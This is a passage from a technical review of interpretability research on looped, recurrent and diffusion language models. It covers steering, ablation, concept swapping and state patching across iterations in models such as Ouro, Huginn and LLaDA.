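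The ratios ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. As a check, the team shuffled the head labels within each iteration and found that heads kept their identities better than chance in every model and dataset. About half of the movement was a drift shared by all heads, and subtracting it lowered Ouro-1.4B's ratio from 0.44 to 0.24. The only visible change in that model came between the first and second iterations, when attention to the first token jumped from near zero to its final level in almost all heads. This is another reason to treat Ouro's first iteration separately.

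These numbers measure only where a head attends, so a head could keep its role while the information it moves changes. They also overlap so much that they amount to only about two independent measurements. Blayney and colleagues provide broader support. They compared the full attention patterns of every layer over eight loops and found that each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops. In Ouro, this similarity broke down when they ran the loop for much longer, so a direction found in the four loops Ouro was trained on may not work in later ones.

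### A progress signal in text diffusion

In masked text diffusion, the input changes over the run as fewer positions remain masked. Two such models, LLaDA and Dream, receive no step number, but *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' activations still contain a measure of progress. The researchers defined progress as the share of answer tokens already filled in, and trained a small neural network at each layer to predict it from a single token's vector. In LLaDA, the predictions explained more than half of the variance in progress at every layer, even though no single vector directly lists the other tokens.

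To change this signal, the team divided progress into 100 bins and averaged the activations in each bin, separately for each layer. If μ(p) is the average at progress p, they replaced the current average with that of a target q:

h ← h − μ(p) + μ(q)

They made this change to every token at one layer. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length, drawn to match how activations normally vary at that step and layer.

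At layer 29 of LLaDA's 32 layers, shifting towards a later stage made the model's token predictions more confident, and shifting towards an earlier stage made them less confident. Larger shifts changed the predictions more. Random vectors produced no consistent trend and changed the predictions about half as much. The team also split the shift into two parts and rescaled each to the original length. The part that lay in the two directions along which the averages varied most had nearly the same effect as the full shift, while the remaining part had no coherent effect.

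Shifts at early layers had little more effect than random vectors. After a change at layer 6, the predicted progress mostly returned to normal by the last layers, except after some shifts to the very end of the run. Rulli and colleagues infer that the later layers recompute the signal.

The signal may represent more than progress. Models are usually more confident when more of the text is visible, so the averages from late steps also contain whatever accompanies confidence. A shift near the output could raise confidence directly. Results on school maths problems suggest such a mixture. Shifting Dream's signal to the end of the run cut its score from 68.8% to 23.1%, largely because the model placed end-of-text tokens near the start of its answers. LLaDA lost at most about 3 points on the same problems.

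A concept direction extracted from a diffusion model should not also encode how far the model has progressed through its steps. If most of the cheerful examples come from late steps and most of the neutral ones from early steps, the difference between their averages will contain progress as well as cheerfulness, and adding it could make the model finish too soon. Taking both groups from the same step, or subtracting each step's average first, avoids this.

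### Separating what carries over from what is new

In a diffusion model, an image feature may last for many steps while its direction gradually changes. Researchers often either train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) at each step, and then have to match the features across steps, or use one set of directions for all steps. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) instead train a single SAE on the whole run, after removing what each step's activation shares with the one before.

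They recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in a 50-step run. After standardising the activations at each point, they fitted a linear map W from each point to the next and kept the residual, the part that the map did not predict:

r(i) = a(i) − W(i)·a(i−1) − b(i)

The SAE then learns from the first activation and the five residuals together. For example, suppose that a feature enters at the third recorded point with size 1 and that every W multiplies it by 0.8. In the raw activations it appears as 0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, but in the residual form as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The SAE can describe it as one event. To recover the feature's direction φ at each point, one runs the maps forward, adding the SAE's new contribution u at each step:

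φ(i) = W(i)·φ(i−1) + u(i)

One feature can have six different directions. Predicting that each activation would equal the previous one explained 57% of the variance at the five later points, and the fitted maps explained 67%. So much of the content keeps its direction, but allowing directions to change explains more of the variance.

Most of the resulting features belonged to one moment. Yeung and colleagues found that 64% of them made at least 60% of their new contribution at a single transition, compared with 4% of those from an SAE trained on the raw run. Part of this gap arises because the measure uses the same fitted maps as the new method. When the measure used plain differences between successive points instead, the figures were 59% and 37%.

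A better test is whether the features can be used to tell when the prompt changed. The team switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known times. They picked the five features whose activity changed most and estimated the time of the switch from when those features normally appear. The estimate was right in 60% of 1,160 cases, while the raw SAE did no better than chance (25%). When the new prompt was used from the start, the method correctly chose the first transition in 260 of 290 cases.

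Separate SAEs for each step identified when the switch happened more accurately than the new method did when a classifier could use all their features (63% against 45%), but they cannot follow one feature through the run. The new method's reconstructions also explain less of the variance in the raw activations than the raw SAE's do (47% against 58%).

The maps W describe which activations tend to follow each other across many images. Two activations may do so only because both depend on the same picture and prompt. Unlike the Jacobian lens, W therefore does not measure the effect of changing an activation. We can use W to pick a candidate direction for each step, but not to predict how long an edit will last.

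### When to pool iterations

Pooling activations from several iterations gives more data for estimating a direction, but it blurs directions that really differ. A reasonable procedure is to keep the iterations separate at first and pool them only after a transfer test:

1. Record the same layer at each iteration, using the same prompts and tokens. Subtract that iteration's average activation.
2. Extract a direction at each iteration from one half of the prompts, then again from the other half. The cosine between the two shows how noisy the estimate is.
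3. Use each direction at every other iteration, on new prompts. Compare it with the direction extracted there, a random direction and one trained on shuffled labels.
4. Repeat the comparison by adding each direction instead of reading with it. Use the same dose relative to the size of the state, and the same distance from the end of the iteration.
5. Pool the iterations between which both reading and writing transfer in both directions. Elsewhere, keep a separate direction for each iteration.

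The second step guards against mistaking noise for a change in meaning. Suppose the estimates from the two halves have a cosine of 0.36 in loop 1 and 0.81 in loop 4. If the true direction is the same in both loops and the errors are independent, a loop-1 estimate and a loop-4 estimate should have a cosine of about √(0.36 × 0.81) = 0.54. A measured cosine of 0.54 would therefore not be evidence that the direction had changed.

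For Ouro, the results so far suggest pooling loops 2 to 4 first and testing loop 1 separately. For a 50-step diffusion run, testing every pair of source and target steps would require 2,500 combinations. Testing six evenly spaced steps requires only 36, and one can add steps wherever transfer begins to fail.

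## How do steering and ablation work in looped language models?

An edit along a direction can fail because later loops undo it, even when the direction keeps its meaning from one loop to the next. The most detailed evidence comes from Wang and Reid, who replaced, removed and added concepts in Ouro-2.6B and Huginn. They ran the same experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer whose 64 layers run once each. All the edits used Jacobian lens directions. Each direction stands for one word and, on average, raises that word's score at a chosen later point.

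### Replacing a concept partway through

Some questions need an intermediate step. To name the capital of the country shaped like a boot, for example, a model first has to identify Italy. If the model uses that concept to find its answer, replacing its representation of Italy with one of France partway through should change the output from Rome to Paris.

The swap moves the state's component along the old concept's direction d₁ onto the new concept's direction d₂. In its simplest form, this is

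h ← h + α(h·d₁)(d₂ − d₁), with α = 1.

If d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), the swap changes h = (3, 1) to (0, 4). In Ouro, Wang and Reid made the swap at every token in a band of middle layers (roughly 24 to 40), using each loop's own lens. They ran 192 trials on countries, months, animals and numbers. A trial succeeded if the final answer changed to fit the new concept.

The swap succeeded in 42% of trials in Qwen. In Ouro, it succeeded in 38% of trials when applied in loops 2, 3 and 4. Swapping in only one loop succeeded 21% of the time for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4. The 95% intervals for loop 2 alone (15–27%) and for all three loops (31–45%) don't overlap, but the single-loop results are too close to rank. These rates include questions the model gets wrong without any edit. Unedited, Ouro answered 42 of 64 questions correctly.

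Editing three loops might work better because the total dose is larger. Wang and Reid's results make this less likely, since doubling the strength of the swap in all three loops cut success from 38% to 7%. If the swap has the form above, α = 2 turns (3, 1) into (−3, 7), with a negative amount of the old concept and far too much of the new one. But they tried double strength only with all three loops, so a somewhat stronger edit in loop 2 alone might still do better than 21%.

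### Why early and late edits fail

Wang and Reid applied the output head at the end of every loop to see where the single-loop swaps went wrong, and recorded how the original and new answers ranked among all tokens. In unedited runs, the original answer typically reached rank 1 by the end of loop 2.

In the failed trials with an edit only in loop 2, the edit worked at first, and the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, it had dropped to 44 and the original answer was back at rank 1. Wang and Reid conclude that later loops recompute the original concept from the context. Ouro receives the prompt only once, but later loops can do this because the swap changes one concept and leaves most of the information about the prompt in the state. In the boot example, loop 3 can derive Italy from "shaped like a boot", just as loop 2 did.

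An edit in loop 4 can't fail this way, since no loop follows it. When loop-4 edits failed, the original answer was already at rank 1 when the loop began, and the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. Wang and Reid attribute this to the old answer having become too settled to displace. But a late edit also leaves the model little computation to turn the new concept into a new answer, and we can't tell these two causes apart from the ranks alone. When the swap covered all three loops and succeeded, the original answer ended at a median rank of 294.

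The averages hide a large difference between kinds of concept. Each cell gives successes out of 48:

| Loops edited in Ouro | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

For countries, editing one loop worked almost as well as editing three, so Wang and Reid's general statement that an edit must span all remaining loops is too strong in that case. The evidence for it comes only from months and animals.

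One possible reason is that country directions are less similar to each other than month directions. Their average cosine is 0.36, against 0.67 for months, so the difference d₂ − d₁ has a length of about 1.13 for countries and 0.81 for months, and the swap changes the activation less for months. This doesn't explain why editing all three loops also helped a lot for animals, whose average cosine is 0.39, almost the same as for countries.

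Rebuilding may also affect other kinds of edits. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) mentions another study of Ouro-2.6B, *Same Head, Different Calls?*, in which patching an attention head's output could lose its effect one loop later.

### Why only the last edit matters in Huginn

Wang and Reid ran Huginn for 16 iterations and edited its activations in three windows, each just before the target of one of their lenses. Swapping the concept in all three windows succeeded in 25 of 192 trials (13%), and swapping it in the last window alone gave the same counts, both in total and in every category. Swapping it in the middle window alone succeeded in only 5 trials.

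A lens direction in Huginn is reliable only within about two iterations of its target, and the targets are four iterations apart. An edit in the second-to-last window moves the state along a direction fitted for iteration 12 rather than for the final output. Huginn also keeps recomputing its content from the encoded prompt, as the input-swap experiment showed, so any effect of the edit has several iterations to fade. Either cause would produce the same result here.

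The comparison doesn't show what a sustained edit would do. If each window covers only the one or two iterations its lens can read, "all windows" leaves gaps of about two iterations, which is long enough for Huginn to recompute the original concept. The first two edits may then be gone before the last one starts. Wang and Reid have lenses aimed at the end of every iteration but used only four for the edits. One could repeat the swap without gaps, or edit the encoded prompt instead.

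Another reason for Huginn's low success rate is that it answered only 28 of the 64 unedited questions correctly, so many trials had no working chain of reasoning to redirect.

### Removing a concept

To test ablation, Wang and Reid used only questions that each model had answered correctly and counted how many answers stayed correct. They first removed only the direction for the concept the question was about. In Qwen, 26 of 36 answers stayed correct. Removing an unrelated word's direction changed no answers in any of the models.

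The next experiment removed ten directions at once. To choose them for each token and layer, a search on an unedited run picked the word direction that best matched the state, subtracted its contribution, and repeated this on the remainder. The first ten directions picked defined the subspace to remove.

| Correct answers left after removing | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2, 3 and 4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
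| Ouro, loop 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Huginn, all three windows | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Removing one direction in Ouro's loop 2 did no visible damage, but removing ten broke 36 of 42 answers. Someone who ran only the first test could wrongly conclude that loop 2 doesn't matter for these questions. Wang and Reid think that later loops can restore a single deleted direction but can't fully restore all ten.

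The single-direction result could also mean that loop 2 holds the concept in several directions, so the ablation never fully removed it and later loops had nothing to restore. The ten-direction result can't settle this, because the search picks whatever words best describe the state. For a question about Italy's capital, those could include "capital" and "Rome" as well as "Italy". The result does show that loop 2 contains something the model depends on and can't easily replace. To tell the two explanations apart, one could measure how readable the concept is just after the ablation and again in loops 3 and 4. If it disappears and then comes back, the later loops rebuilt it.

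If ablating a concept in an early loop has no effect, the concept may still matter, so it is worth repeating the ablation in the last loop and with more directions. The sample may also be too small to detect an effect. Even with no failures in 42 questions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%.

Unlike replacement, removal in Ouro works almost as well in the last loop alone as in all three. Removing the single direction only in loop 4 broke 10 answers, compared with 12 when it was removed in all three loops and none when it was removed only in loop 2. The damage in loop 4 suggests that the answer is not completely settled before that loop, since removing the concept should otherwise do no harm.

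The ten-direction test damaged Qwen much less, leaving 23 of 36 answers correct. We can't attribute the whole difference to looping, because lens directions describe Qwen's state less well. Fifty of them account for about 4% of its variance, compared with 10% in Huginn and 22% in Ouro, so removing ten probably takes out a smaller part of what Qwen is using.

### What later loops recompute

To rebuild a concept, later loops must read the prompt's information again. Mu and Wang studied this re-reading by moving parts of Ouro's attention between loops. In attention, a token's query is compared with other tokens' keys to determine how much of each token's value it receives.

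Ouro models read short scenes with facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then had to name the color in Bob's box. A model's answer was whichever of four colors it ranked highest. Ouro-2.6B was right 65% of the time after loop 1 and 99.5% after loop 3. Ouro-1.4B went from 58% to 94%. Both models could answer questions about a single fact almost perfectly from loop 1 onwards.

When Mu and Wang held the final token's queries at their loop-1 values during loops 2 to 4, the whole improvement disappeared. Freezing an unrelated token's queries did not reduce it. They also copied loop-3 queries into loop 1, layer by layer and head by head. Among the questions that loop 1 got wrong and loop 3 got right, this corrected 97% in Ouro-2.6B and 90% in Ouro-1.4B. Queries from a different question corrected 21% and 24%, which is about chance. So at least on this task, the information about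 the facts available in loop 1 is good enough if the final token has the right queries.

The facts' own values also matter, but freezing experiments can be hard to interpret. In Ouro-2.6B, freezing only the values of the two relevant facts at loop 1 lowered accuracy to well below its loop-1 level. Freezing the keys as well did much less harm and kept 41% of the improvement. Much of the damage from freezing values alone therefore seems to come from combining old values with new keys, which the model never does by itself. Any patch between loops could cause a similar mismatch.

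On real two-step questions with supporting passages, the copied queries helped much less. They corrected 34% of Ouro-2.6B's errors, compared with 19% when the queries came from another question, and made no clear difference in Ouro-1.4B. Mu and Wang did not overwrite a concept and then freeze the queries, which would directly test whether new queries allow later loops to rebuild the concept.

### Redirecting an answer and adding a new thought

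Wang and Reid used two further tests to distinguish changing what a model is about to say from giving it something new to report. In the first, they replaced the concept the model had already computed and was about to name with another. The replacement appeared among the top five predicted tokens in 98% of Huginn's trials (124 of 126), 80% of Ouro's and 69% of Qwen's.

In the second test, they added a concept unrelated to the prompt and asked the model to name what it was thinking of. At the strongest dose, Ouro's top answer was the added concept 31% of the time. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100 tokens at any dose. In Qwen, the best rank for an added concept was 173.

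The word "lightning" is a typical example. As the dose increased, its rank improved from 7,524 to 8 in Ouro and from 10,533 to 189 in Qwen. In Huginn, it improved from 15,969 to 3,755 at the first small dose, but larger doses brought it only to 3,151. The addition clearly changed Huginn's predictions, but never enough for the model to output the concept's name.

Wang and Reid attribute the difference to training. Ouro's training required a readable state after every loop, while Huginn's only encouraged one indirectly, by varying the number of loops. They think this indirect pressure is enough for redirecting existing content, but that reporting new content needs explicit training at every loop.

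I don't think the two tests isolate new content well enough to support this.

The swap acted at every token, including the one from which the model produces its answer. The addition acted only on the tokens of the user's instruction, so attention had to carry the concept to the answer. In Huginn, the effective swap was also applied shortly before the output, along directions that raise the score of the concept's word, which makes it close to editing the answer. When the model had to use the swapped concept to find a different word, Huginn succeeded only 13% of the time. A fairer comparison would apply both interventions at the same tokens and iterations.

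The training explanation also rests on a single model with training at every loop. Wang and Reid tested one pretrained checkpoint from each family, and Ouro and Huginn differ in architecture and size as well as training. They repeated the experiments on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version with further training on reasoning, and got nearly the same results: 35% success for the three-loop swap, 17% for loop 2 alone, and again 31% for added concepts. This suggests that the pattern survives fine-tuning, but the two Ouro models share their pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about other looped models. Training two small models that differ only in whether the loss covers every loop would be a much better test.

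### Steering towards correct answers

Changing which concept a model uses is easier than making it reason better. Kirin's attempts to steer Ouro towards correct answers failed, although the setup worked. The added directions changed the output, more so at higher strengths, and their effect lasted for about 32 tokens. One method trained a small steering component with reinforcement learning. This component raised the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

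Kirin also trained Ouro so that a fixed direction, added at layer 24 of the first loop, would accompany correct answers. Adding the direction after this training changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 5.0. Rebuilding in the three remaining loops might have weakened the edit, but Kirin's suspected cause of the steering failures in general is that ordinary training never tied these directions to success.

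### Swapping layers

Another way to disturb a looped model is to change the order of its layers. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2026) compares four models that each apply 24 layers but differ in how many have their own weights. One runs the same four layers six times. Another has four separate layers at each end and runs a middle block of four layers four times. The third is an ordinary 24-layer model, and the fourth is a "depth-grown" model, which started shallow and gained layers during training by copying its middle ones.

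Swapping a single middle layer hurt the fully looped model considerably more than the other three models, both in predicting the last word of a passage and in tracking the values of variables. The partly looped model was about as robust as the ordinary one. Kapl and colleagues conclude that a fully looped model depends more on the order of its layers, and that separate layers at the start and end restore robustness.

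A simpler explanation, that the fully looped model suffers the same fault six times, doesn't seem to fit the results. The paper doesn't state whether a swap affected one pass through the block or every pass. If it affected only one, repetition can't be the explanation. If it affected every pass, the partly looped model had the fault four times and should have suffered too. For example, if each fault preserved 90% of performance, the ordinary model would keep 90%, the partly looped model 66% and the fully looped model 53%. The partly looped model should then have been closer to the fully looped one than to the ordinary one, and it wasn't.

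Where layers are swapped may matter more than how often. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found that swapping single layers in unlooped models did little harm except near the input. A fully looped model uses the same layers at the input and in the middle, so a swap on every pass would damage this sensitive stage. The partly looped model has separate input layers, which the swap would not affect. To test this, one could swap two layers in only one pass, trying each of the six passes in turn.

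Ablation studies can avoid the problem by counting each firing of a component separately. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) did this for attention heads in a model that runs its middle eight layers twice. The researchers replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages, focusing on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. When they ablated larger shares of these heads, the looped model lost more of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt than an ordinary model did. Both models apply 36 layers and lost the same share of head firings, so the looped model's greater loss was not due to more firings being ablated. However, strong induction heads tended to recur in both passes, so the ablation could still remove both firings of the same head.

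## Can a change to the state select what the next loop computes?

The edits in the previous section mostly changed which concept a looped model was using. Changing the state might also alter what the next loop does, for example by making it take two steps of a calculation instead of one. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang tested this on small looped transformers that follow paths through a graph. They froze the weights and changed only the state entering the loop.

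### One step or two from the same weights

The prompt lists ten arrows among ten nodes, with one arrow leaving each node and one arriving. It then gives a starting node and a number of steps, and the model has to name the node where the walk ends. The model runs a block of two layers six times. It was trained on walks of one to eight steps and scored only on its answer after the sixth loop, so training did not force it to take a fixed number of steps per loop. In the copy that Wu and colleagues used most, the predicted node typically moved ahead by two, two, one, one and one steps in loops 2 to 6. In three other copies, which differed only in their random seed, it moved ahead two steps in each of loops 2 to 5 and then stopped.

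For example, a five-node graph might have the arrows 1→3, 3→5, 5→2, 2→4 and 4→1. Eight steps from node 1 lead through 3, 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5 to node 2, so the model should answer 2 after its six loops. Wu and colleagues then run a seventh loop and want to choose whether it gives node 4 (one step past the answer) or node 1 (two steps past it), while the prompt still specifies eight steps.

To make this choice, they apply a learned map M to every token's vector before the seventh loop:

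h(7) = F(M(h(6))), where M(h) = Dh + A(Bh) + b.

D rescales each of the vector's 256 numbers separately, B compresses the vector to 48 numbers, A expands those back to 256, and b is a constant vector. Adding and removing a direction d are both special cases in which D leaves h unchanged. The map adds the direction when A(Bh) is zero and b = αd, and removes it when A(Bh) = −(h·d)d and b is zero.

M has 25,088 trainable parameters, but it processes each token separately. The arrow 2→4 is stored at other tokens, so M can't retrieve it for the answer token. The frozen block has to retrieve it.

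Wu and colleagues fitted one map for a single step and another for two steps, then tested them on graphs that were in neither the model's nor the maps' training data. Without a map, the seventh loop gave the next node 48.2% of the time. The one-step map raised this to 99.6%, and the two-step map reached its own target 98.2% of the time.

### Using the maps repeatedly

Applying the one-step map before both the seventh and eighth loops should lead from node 2 to node 4 and then to node 1. This worked in 93.6% of cases, compared with 48.3% when the researchers left out the second map. Applying a one-step map and a two-step map should lead to node 3 in either order, so the order affected the result only through the states that the controlled loops leave behind. The result was right 65.3% of the time with the one-step map first and 74.5% with the two-step map first.

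Accuracy drops quickly with more loops:

| Maps applied | 1 extra loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step every time | 99.6% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Two-step every time | 98.0% | 68.1% | 23.4% | 10.8% | 10.6% |
| Random mixtures | 99.0% | 78.9% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 10.1% |

With ten nodes, 10.1% is about what guessing would give. On a second set of graphs, mixtures also scored 10.1% at the eighth extra loop, while running the loop without any maps scored 16.2%, so by then the maps were lowering the score. Repeating the original answer scored 17.1%, because some walks return to where they were.

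The collapse likely occurs because the researchers fitted the maps only to states produced by six ordinary loops, and each controlled loop produces a state less like those. As in the linear recursion described earlier, each loop starts with the mismatch left by the previous one. Independent random errors don't explain the collapse, since a 99.6% success rate per loop would still give 98.8% accuracy after three loops. Computing a new correction at each loop might work better than reusing a fixed map.

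The result also depends on the copy of the model. Three copies normally move two nodes per loop, and in these the map that matches that step works much better when repeated. Using the two-step map twice was right 85% to 98% of the time, compared with 18% to 23% for using the one-step map twice.

Fitting a map for repeated use keeps it accurate for more loops, but accuracy still drops beyond the loops used for fitting. Wu and colleagues fitted maps over 16 loops in twelve models of eight-node graphs, using states that the maps had helped to produce. On new graphs, accuracy was 97.4% over loops 9 to 16 and 35.1% over loops 17 to 32.

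They found a similar limit for parity, where the model has to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The model runs one loop per bit. It was trained on strings of up to 20 bits, and the map was trained on strings of 20 to 40. In the copy that benefited most, the map raised accuracy from 45.1% to 73.7% over lengths 101 to 500. Two other copies gained about 20 points and 1 point over the same lengths. Over lengths 505 to 1,000, the map lowered that first copy's accuracy from 47.6% to 36.4%.

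Part of the benefit comes from timing. Without the map, the correct answer drifted about one loop earlier for every 100 bits, and the model no longer gave it by the time its answer counted. The map reduced this drift to about 0.2 loops per 100 bits. But in the copy that gained 1 point, the drift got worse, so timing can't explain every gain.

### What the map changes inside the loop

An attention head's output is αV, where the pattern α sets how much the head reads from each token and V holds the tokens' values. A map could work by changing either one. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues copied the pattern from a steered run into an unsteered run on the same prompt, keeping the unsteered run's values.

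The researchers also did this in Ouro-2.6B. The prompts described ten people passing a letter to one another and asked who would have it after eight passes. The researchers fine-tuned Ouro on prompts with one to four passes, froze it, and fitted a map on prompts with one to eight. They applied the map before loops 2, 3 and 4, and patched sixteen selected heads in loop 4. The graph results below are averages over three copies, which the researchers chose because the copies' loops mixed single and double steps.

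| Run | Graph models, one step | Ouro, eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 39.2% | 0 of 256 |
| No map, with steered patterns | 61.6% | 248 of 256 |
| Map | 99.7% | 251 of 256 |
| Map, with unsteered patterns | 68.1% | 0 of 256 |

Copying just the patterns produced almost the whole effect in Ouro but only about a third of it in the graph models (22 of 60 points). Ouro scored zero when the researchers copied only the values, or when they took the patterns from an unrelated graph, the wrong loop or other heads.

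In the graph models, copying patterns between runs could also switch one operation for the other. Copying from the two-step run into the one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the other direction raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

A further test used two different graphs. Suppose node 3 leads to 7 in the first graph and to 9 in the second, and a head in the first run reads the arrow that leaves node 3. Copying only the head's pattern into the second run should make it read the same arrow there and return 9, while copying its whole output should make it return 7. Pattern patches gave the predicted answer in 77.8% of cases in the graph models and 71.1% in Ouro, while output patches did so in 80.9% and 93.8%.

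An attention pattern specifies where to read, though, which isn't quite the same as specifying an operation. By Ouro's fourth loop, the steered run may already have located the sentence that contains the answer. Copying a pattern that points to that sentence could then make the unsteered run produce the answer, even if it had followed none of the path. The experiments show that the steered answer reaches the output through attention, but not how the earlier loops located the sentence. Patching only loop 2 and letting the unsteered run continue would test that better.

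Steering doesn't always work by redirecting attention. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention patterns while steering three ordinary chat models, and performance fell by only 8.83%. But *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that steering a model's attention queries works by redirecting attention, sometimes away from tokens the task needs.

### Does the map select an operation or add one?

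The one-step and two-step maps might only select operations that the block learned in training, or they might do some of the computation themselves. To find out, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-loop models, using the same initial weights and training examples within each pair. One model's training loss covered only the answer after loop 8, while the other's also covered the earlier loops and rewarded the model for advancing one node in each. The researchers then fitted maps to make the model stay put, move one node or move two nodes in a ninth loop.

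| Map before the ninth loop | Trained on the final answer only | Trained on every loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | stays, 100% | moves one node, 100% |
| Stay | 100% | 100% |
| One step | 66.5% | 100% |
| Two steps | 50.5% | 13.2% |

In all five pairs, the model trained only on final answers had higher two-step accuracy. The block's training should have mattered much less if the map could add a second step by itself. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that steering relies on algorithms the block has learned.

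Other results suggest that the map alone does little of the computation. In a mixed sequence, the answer read straight after the second map, before the loop had run, was right 0.66% of the time, compared with 78.9% after the loop. Another experiment used Qwen3-8B, turned into a looped model by running all 36 of its layers repeatedly, on tasks such as doubling a number several times. Stopping after four controlled loops gave 25.6% accuracy on the longer problems. Four more rounds gave 89.7% with the map and network together, 28.6% with the network alone, and 31.3% with the map alone. The map-only comparison is a little unfair, since the map wasn't trained to work without the network.

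But I wouldn't conclude that a map can only choose among steps the model already takes.

Without intervention, the models trained on every loop always moved to the next node, but the stay map kept them at the current node every time. The map may have set the state back to the previous node, so that the block's usual step returned it to the current one. If so, the map changed the result by rearranging information already in the state, while the block performed the same operation as before.

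A frozen network can also do more with a learned input than its training would suggest, so a map that works doesn't by itself prove that training taught the block the operation. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze transformers with random weights and trained only the input token and position vectors and the output layer. These models reached 100% accuracy on four tasks. In one, the model had to find an earlier marker and return the value beside it, which is much like following a single arrow. For that task, training the input vectors alone was enough. The comparison isn't exact, because choosing a separate vector for every token gives more freedom than M has.

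The most direct test of this would keep the trained model for the first eight loops and the output, use a block with random weights for the ninth, and fit the map again. Wu and colleagues don't report this control. If the one-step map still worked, the block's training would not be necessary for that step. The low two-step scores already make this unlikely for double steps, although a more flexible map or longer fitting might raise those scores.

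Training can change the step size more dependably. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to combine a sequence of symbols and give the running result at every position. Models trained with as many loops as symbols solved one more position per loop, those with half as many loops solved two, and those with a quarter as many solved four. When the researchers further trained models that solved one position per loop, using fewer loops, the number of positions solved per loop at least doubled in all eight runs. This training changes the weights, so it is much less convenient than a map that one can switch on for a single loop.

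### Do later loops use the nodes along the path?

Editing the state can redirect a walk partway through only if later loops continue from the node in the state. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with walks of up to 15 steps around a cycle of 16 nodes. The main model ran a block of four layers eight times and learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer model never learned it with the same training settings, but learned it in four of five runs with a lower learning rate.

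Linear probes on the looped model's state could read the nodes along the path, and in most runs the nodes became readable in order. On eight-step walks, models with eight or sixteen loops advanced roughly one node per loop, while a model with four loops advanced several. In the ordinary model that had learned the task, the nodes became readable at nearly the same point, near the last layers.

To test whether the looped model uses this information, Sesodia and colleagues took a second prompt with the same graph but a different starting node and copied its state into the original run, at the position just before the answer and at the answer's first digit. On six-step walks, copying after the second loop made every answer match the second prompt's in two of the three main runs. In the third, this happened only when they copied after the sixth loop. An untrained model gave neither prompt's answer.

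These results show that the copied state determines the answer, but the state might not represent the current node in a reusable way. It could still contain the second prompt's starting node or, by the sixth loop, the answer itself. A harder test copies the state from a prompt with a different graph. If the state records that the walk has reached node 5, the remaining loops should follow the original graph's arrows from node 5. This happened more often than chance in only one of five runs, at a rate of 19% against 6% by chance.

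The evidence is stronger for a model that stores its facts in the weights. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied a six-loop model that follows chains of ten facts, each leading from one entity to the next. They copied only the part of the state that a probe uses to tell entities apart, at a single token. When they did this before one of loops 2 to 5, the final answer followed the copied entity in 79% to 97% of cases. When they instead made equally large changes in random directions, it did so in 10% to 21%.

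They also copied the state from chains that reached the same entity by a different route. The model still gave the original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so the copied part seems to represent the entity and very little of the path that led to it. These results all come from one trained model, and the two chains always had the same relations left to follow.

A stricter test of Massoli's model would keep the copied entity and change the next relation. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran an equivalent test on an ordinary language model that writes down its current state after each move in a puzzle. They edited the hidden representation of one written state and left the text unchanged. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for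 random edits. When they kept the edit and changed the move, the result changed to match.

Later loops may not keep a copied state, even when they can use it. Zhang and colleagues copied the state at already solved positions from one input's run into another's. One model kept the copied results at 97% to 100% of positions. Another, which solves a similar task, returned to the results for its own input at 99% of positions. Both were looped transformers trained on running results, so we can't tell from the architecture and type of task whether an edit will last.

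## What do interventions on successive reasoning steps show?

Latent reasoning models keep every hidden vector they produce, so when a model answers after an edit, it can still read the unedited vectors from earlier steps as well as the edited one. Ordinary language models that write out their reasoning also keep their earlier steps, but they must choose a token at each new step.

### How Coconut and CODI work

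*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, which feeds the last layer's hidden vector, called a continuous thought, back into the model as the next input. An ordinary language model instead picks a token and uses its embedding as the next input. After a set number of continuous thoughts, a marker switches the model back to text.

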